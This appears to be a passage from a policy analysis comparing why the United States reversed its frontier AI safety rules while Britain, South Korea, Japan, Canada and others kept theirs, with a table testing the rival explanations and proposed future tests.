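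However, the administration has also opposed rules that had no connection to Biden. It told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), and it wanted to override state laws defended by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. The Utah case looks more like a general dislike of binding rules or a wish to keep control in Washington, since hostility to "woke AI" can't explain it.

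Outside the United States, AI safety policy should be most secure where the right helped to found it, as in Britain, where the Conservatives created the AI safety institute, and South Korea, where both main parties wrote the AI law. In Canada and Australia, centre-left governments founded the institutes, and no conservative government has yet had to decide whether to keep them.

### Too few tests elsewhere

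The other countries may look more stable only because their policies have not been tested in the same way. Of the four changes of ruling party, only those in the United States and Germany moved power from left to right, and Germany could not repeal the EU's rules by itself. The United States is therefore the only one of the nine countries where a right-wing government inherited a frontier AI policy from the left and was free to cancel it.

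Research on other parliaments suggests that the American right is less unusual than it looks. Chueri and Törnberg (*Meeting the Coming Wave*, 2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and checked samples against human coders. Among speeches that took a clear view, conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented AI as an opportunity in roughly 80% to 86% of theirs, while the radical left presented it as a threat in about 90%. Speakers from the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards opportunity.

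The study is indirect evidence about frontier safety, because a party that welcomes AI at work might still want the state to test dangerous models. It also leaves out South Korea. Its most useful finding here is that right-wing parties sound alike in many countries, which suggests that American institutions did not create the right's preference for fewer rules.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties, after allowing for ideology, country and year. American Republicans didn't fit this pattern in 2024, when they promised lighter rules while out of the White House. One reason may be that Biden had imposed duties on AI developers. Governments in most other countries had imposed few, so opposition parties there could more easily complain that the government was doing too little.

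Voters in other countries may also be open to division over AI. Borwein et al. surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI, and found that their beliefs already followed party lines. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt. Some of the conditions for a party conflict therefore exist in Canada too, but its governments have not fought one over frontier AI.

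This explanation fits every country, but partly because it can be tested only when a right-wing party takes over a policy from the left. It also leaves out some relevant evidence. Labour could have closed an institute the Conservatives had founded, but enlarged it, and Sanae Takaichi, a conservative from the same party as her predecessor, promised the Japanese institute more staff. Continuity was easier in these cases than in the United States, but the new leaders still had a choice.

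### Checking the explanations against other countries

| Explanation | What it predicts elsewhere | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | New governments cancel policies that have no statute | South Korea kept its law | The British institute survived without a statute |
| Rivalry around the president | Presidential systems reverse policy; parliamentary ones keep it | Britain and Japan kept their institutes | South Korea kept its law; Canada's opposition fought the AI bill |
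| Campaign money | Binding rules do better where the law limits political money | None clear | Britain and Canada limit such money but have no frontier law |
| American companies | Countries without frontier companies regulate more | European Union | Britain, Canada and Australia |
| Association with one party | Policy survives where the right helped to found it | Britain, South Korea and Japan | None so far; Canada and Australia untested |
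| Too few tests | A right-wing government cancels a left-wing policy if it can | None; Germany tried to delay the EU rules but could not | None so far |

The weakest explanation for the reversal is that the AI companies are based in the United States. They were based there under both Biden and Trump, and company location does not predict which other countries passed laws. Campaign money is also a weak explanation for the reversal, though it may help explain why Congress has passed no law since.

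Governing by executive order only partly explains the divergence. It made the reversal possible on the first day of Trump's second term, but new governments elsewhere kept policies that were just as easy to undo. Rivalry around the president is also only a partial explanation, since South Korea has a presidential system and bitterly opposed parties but did not reverse its policy.

The American reversal has several possible causes. A Republican replaced a Democrat, the policy was closely associated with the Democrat's other priorities, and power moved from left to right. The United States is the only country that cancelled its frontier duties, and all three conditions were present there, so it is unclear from the record which mattered most. South Korea does not help separate them, because its parties had written the law together and an incoming president had no opponent's policy to reject.

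### What would separate them

A Democratic president taking office in 2029 would provide the most direct test, because that president would inherit Trump's 2026 order on frontier models and the renamed testing institute. If partisan rivalry drives policy, a Democrat would probably cancel or replace them. If Republicans objected specifically to Biden and "woke AI", a Democrat would have little reason to do so and might well expand them.

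An earlier hint could come in 2027, when the new Congress decides whether to increase the institute's budget. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed AI safety measures after the summer's cyber incidents. If Trump signed a testing law that had Democratic support, it would weaken the case that each party automatically opposes the other's policies. It would also begin a proper test of whether statutes last longer than executive orders, though that test would not be complete until the next change of president.

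Votes on such a law could also show whether campaign money affected how members voted. The votes of newly elected members with no previous record on AI would be more informative than those of all the members each network supported, because donors choose candidates who already agree with them. They would be especially informative if the new members whom Leading the Future supported voted differently from similar members of their own party.

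Elections in Britain and Canada could help show whether the survival of an AI safety institute depends on which party founded it. Both countries must hold general elections by 2029, and conservative parties could win either. The Conservatives created the British institute, while the Liberals created the Canadian one. If conservative governments closed the Canadian institute but kept the British one, the founding party would seem to matter. If they closed both, a preference on the right for a smaller state would be the better explanation. If they kept both, the American reversal would look much more like a product of American politics.
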